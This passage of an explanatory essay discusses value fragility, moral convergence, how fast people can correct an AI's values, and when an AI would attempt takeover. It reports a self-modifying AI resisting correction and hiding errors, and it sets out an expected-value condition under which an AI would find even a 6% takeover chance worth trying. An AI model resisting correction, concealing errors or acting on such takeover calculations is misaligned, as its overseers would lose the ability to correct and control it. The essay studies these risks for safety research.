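A machine could learn how people prefer to deliberate only if they already have such preferences, and Dai doubts that they do. Someone would first have to work out which kinds of deliberation are better than others, or at least good enough, which he considers a very hard problem in philosophy and social science. For example, should people reflect alone or in groups? May they take drugs that make them more open-minded, or listen to an extremely persuasive AI? Different answers could lead the same person to different values.

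Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that nobody can spend their whole life trying to match the self they would become in ideal conditions, and that at some point they have to create themselves. For example, a woman might be choosing between a monastery and a political career. Ten years of prayer might convince her that a quiet life is best, while ten years of campaigning might convince her that it is a waste. Both future selves would be well informed and sincere, so asking what she would want after reflection doesn't give her a single answer, and she has to decide which experiences to trust.

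Yudkowsky saw this possibility in 2004. He thought different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable end points, each the best by its own standard. Even a bird singing outside the programmers' window might affect which one humanity reached. He didn't mind, as long as humanity ended up in a nice place to live. His attitude is reasonable on easygoing moral views, but on fussy ones, two nice places could differ enormously in value.

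In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith separates value fragility from the claim that people with slightly different psychologies will reach different values on reflection. Either could be true without the other. A process of correction is fragile only when small differences survive reflection and do serious harm. If reflection brings nearly everyone to the same values, it hardly matters how bad slightly different values would be, and if people still reach different values, this matters little unless the differences lead to much worse outcomes.

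#### Would people agree in the end?

*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay, gives several reasons to doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them. One is that people today agree mostly about goods such as health, which hedonists and their critics both find useful. This agreement may not last once people can design whole lives.

People also haven't reflected for very long. Two walkers who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go. If their directions differ by five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart at that point but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles.

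Past moral progress gives limited reassurance, because slaves, workers and women could protest and organise. Chickens can't, and people kill around 200 million of them a day. People could even design digital minds that never complain about bad treatment.

Better advice may not help much either. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them put it into practice. People might use superintelligent advisers in the same way. Forethought adds that if there is an objective moral truth, it might seem too alien for people to want to act on it.

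Unlike the walkers in the comparison, people talk to each other. Walkers who kept calling out and adjusting their direction could stay together for 100 miles, and Yudkowsky's fourth step is meant to capture this kind of influence. But they could also all go the wrong way together. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many people would call this an improvement, but the same kind of pressure can also spread a bad view.

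### How fast can people correct mistakes?

Even if nobody knows where reflection should end, people can often recognise a mistake and fix it. Grace argued in her 2019 essay that AI with slightly wrong values need not ruin the future unless it takes over suddenly. If it becomes a large part of the world gradually, people can keep modifying it and building better systems. The outcome then depends on how quickly people correct the AI's values compared with how quickly it gains influence.

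Grace pointed out that the world already works somewhat like this. Companies, political movements and some individuals push in directions that most people wouldn't choose, while laws, social pressure and campaigns push back. She found this fairly alarming, but didn't think it was obvious that imperfect AI would make it worse.

A small model with invented numbers shows how much speed can matter. It uses the two-good example, where the ideal weights are equal. An AI starts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which would lose 40% of the value if the AI were in charge. Each year, people remove 20% of the remaining error. The AI starts with control of 1% of important decisions, and its share doubles at regular intervals. When its share reaches 50%, correction stops, and the AI goes on to control everything with the weights it has at that point.

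| Time for the AI's influence to double | Time until correction stops | Final weights | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11.3 years | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 2.8 years | 0.71 and 0.29 | 10% |
| 3 months | 1.4 years | 0.79 and 0.21 | 19% |

In all three cases, the AI starts with the same bad values and people correct them at the same rate. Only the time available for correction differs. Grace also thought that values locked in too early might still produce a wonderful future, though not the best one possible. A loss of 19% in the model could fit that description.

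The model assumes that the AI lets people correct it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a self-modifying agent with a fixed utility function won't let anyone change that function, because the change would make the future worse by the agent's current standards. Such an agent might resist correction long before it controls half of all decisions. It might also hide its errors, and people would then remove 20% of the errors they could see and none of the hidden ones.

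Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested a way to keep correction possible even if an AI gains power quickly. If the AI understood and respected people's wish to stay in control, it would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could correct its other values later. This safeguard depends heavily on one value, and it would fail if the AI lacked that value or had a strange idea of what counts as permission.

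Slow growth isn't necessarily safe. One commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that people could let an AI become more powerful than most other actors combined because each step seemed worthwhile. Dai worried that advanced AI might be humanity's last good chance to correct its mistakes. Even if AI improved on the present, people might be stuck with any errors that remained.

#### When the correctors change too

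Correction brings an AI's values closer to those of the people correcting it, so the result is only as good as their values. If people's weights had drifted to 0.8 and 0.2 by the time they finished correcting the AI, a perfectly corrected AI would lose 20% of the value by our standards.

The AI might also cause the drift. Suppose that each year the AI moves 20% of the way towards people's values, as before, but people also move 20% of the way towards the AI's. The two meet halfway, at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and lose about 8% of the value. By then they agree, so nobody sees anything to correct. If people move only 5% of the way each year, the two meet at 0.58 and 0.42 and the loss is about 1%.

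One writer on AI safety fears that something similar could happen even if AI does exactly what people want. Future technology, including genetic engineering, may make human desires easy to change. An AI that follows those desires while helping to reshape them would be like a self-driving car that steers wherever a weathervane on its bonnet points. Most people might approve of each change, but after many changes our descendants might share almost none of our values. The writer put the chance of this at roughly 50%.

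A critic replied that a superintelligence would be clever enough to foresee this, and that it could cure diseases, prevent people from building other superintelligences and then switch itself off. But its intelligence helps only if the AI gives weight to what earlier people would have wanted. An AI that serves only the people alive at the time has no reason to protect the values people held in 2026.

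The writer doesn't want to freeze today's values either, and suggests allowing only changes that earlier generations would probably endorse after enough reflection. This would rule out fashions, but we would still have to decide what counts as good reflection.

### Why would anyone seize control?

Correction ends if somebody seizes control, so it also matters whether the fragility of value makes a seizure more likely. Carlsmith distinguishes how bad the future would be under a ruler with slightly wrong values from how much an agent with such values would want to become the ruler. Yudkowsky's original argument was about the first, but people often use fragility to explain the second as well.

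If an AI can take over very easily, the fragility of value has little to do with its motive for doing so. Carlsmith imagines an AI that would get 99% of what it wants in a world run by people. It might still take over for the last 1% if it were nearly certain to succeed without doing anything it strongly disliked. Even an AI with excellent values could have this motive, unless it objected to taking over in itself. One version of Yudkowsky's procedure for finding humanity's volition could also put a superintelligence in charge of the galaxies and have it refuse all attempts to stop it.

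When a takeover might fail, fragility matters much more. Suppose the AI values ruling at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and a world run by people at *s*. If we ignore any dislike of the methods it would have to use, trying to take over makes sense when

probability of success > s

An AI that would be fairly happy in our world, with an *s* of 0.9, needs a better than 90% chance of success. But if values are fragile, the AI may think that people will waste the universe, just as we think the AI would. Its *s* might then be 0.05, which makes even a 6% chance worth taking. Carlsmith suggests that this partly explains why many people expect humans and AIs to be enemies by default.

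This motive is weaker if the AI cares mostly about the near future, because people won't have remade the galaxies by then, or if it has goals that a takeover would interfere with, such as following instructions or finishing a task well. Some values also aren't fragile. An AI that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with almost any human future, and one that mainly wants to prevent suffering would be satisfied with any future that contains little of it.

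#### What changes when there are many agents?

Having many agents can make a takeover less attractive. If ten AIs with different values have to cooperate to overthrow people, each might get only a tenth of the universe. For an AI whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, the value of a successful takeover falls from 1 to 0.1. With an *s* of 0.05, a takeover attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%, instead of above 5%.

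It is less clear that having many rulers makes the future better for someone whose values none of them share. Carlsmith notes that many people expect it to, but he hasn't found a strong argument for this. One of the rulers might happen to have your values, but this is still unlikely if the match must be exact. Competition might prevent anyone from pursuing their goals to extremes, but he couldn't think of a convincing example. He takes more seriously the idea that people with different values produce something healthier when they have to deal with each other, though he says someone still needs to explain how this happens.

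The need for correction partly explains why it can help for many groups to hold power. A single ruler who forgets an important value may never hear an objection they have to take seriously. When many groups hold power, a group that notices the omission can argue, refuse to cooperate or set a better example. This doesn't help if every group has forgotten the same value, or if the groups combine their goals into one fixed plan.

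People can also give AIs less reason to seize power by sharing some of it. If an AI can get 99% of what it wants from a small share of resources, a reliable promise of that share raises its *s* to 0.99. The promise raises *s* much less for an AI that always wants more, and none of this works unless the AI believes people will keep their word.

### Respecting other people's choices

Carlsmith suggests that an agent can avoid some fragility by being "nice", meaning that it cares at least somewhat about how things go by other agents' standards. If an alien ruler wants you to get what you want, you will get some of it when the alien succeeds, even if the two of you have nothing else in common.

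But the ruler has to know what you want. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that two agents may disagree widely about what would satisfy one of them in extreme, unfamiliar conditions. There may not even be a correct answer. A well-meaning ruler could therefore give you a future you would hate.

Another commenter proposed that agents respect each other's autonomy instead. Each agent would control its own part of the world and want others to control theirs, and it might help them defend their parts. Unlike a quantiliser, such an agent could still optimise as hard as it liked within its own part. It wouldn't need to understand your tastes, because it would leave you the resources and let you decide how to use them.

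In the two-good example, value rises in proportion to the budget. You lose 100% of the value if an agent that cares about only one good controls everything, and 50% if it leaves you half the budget. If you are one of a hundred agents with equal shares and nobody else produces anything you value, you lose 99%, which is hardly better than losing everything. But someone with easygoing values, who mainly wants a good life for their own community, might get nearly everything they want from a hundredth of the universe.

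Respect for autonomy would therefore make many other omissions less harmful, but someone could leave it out too. The commenter wasn't sure whether agents would keep it after reflection. They could also keep it but apply it too narrowly, for instance to adult humans but not to digital minds. Babies and animals need protection as well as freedom. If one agent uses its own territory to create enormous suffering, those who care about the victims may lose more than they gain from being left alone.

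### Trading towards a good future

People who never agree about what is good may still be able to bargain. Forethought considers this the most likely route to a mostly great future if such futures are a narrow target. A collector of Roman coins can get most of the coins he wants with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because their owners would rather have his money. Groups with different moral views could make similar trades. Those who want an ordinary, pleasant utopia might take the Milky Way and total utilitarians might take the other galaxies, which would give both groups almost everything they hoped for.

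They could also produce something that serves both views. If one group cared only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. In the two-good example, a group that wanted only *a* could never share a budget with one that wanted only *b* without loss, but neither group would have to give up very much if one thing could provide both goods at once.

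Arguments like these made MacAskill more hopeful. His guess for a surviving humanity has risen from less than 1% to between 5% and 10%.

Trade works best when people want different things, and badly when several groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that cares about nature. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes another difficult case, in which some people think a great future must remain recognisably human and others think it must be run by very different successors. They could divide the galaxies, unless either group cares what happens in all of them.

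Greater wealth won't necessarily make people more generous in these bargains. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wishes, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, may have no limit.

Bargaining can also make the future worse. Someone who knows that you hate cruelty to animals can threaten to be cruel to them unless you pay. On views that give extra weight to bad things, if they carry out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose their resources to those who do.

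A moral view can gain from trade only if somebody with power holds it. Suppose one person in 10,000 would reach the right view after reflection. If eight billion people each had some power, 800,000 of them could bargain for it. If 100 people chosen at random controlled everything, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of them held it.
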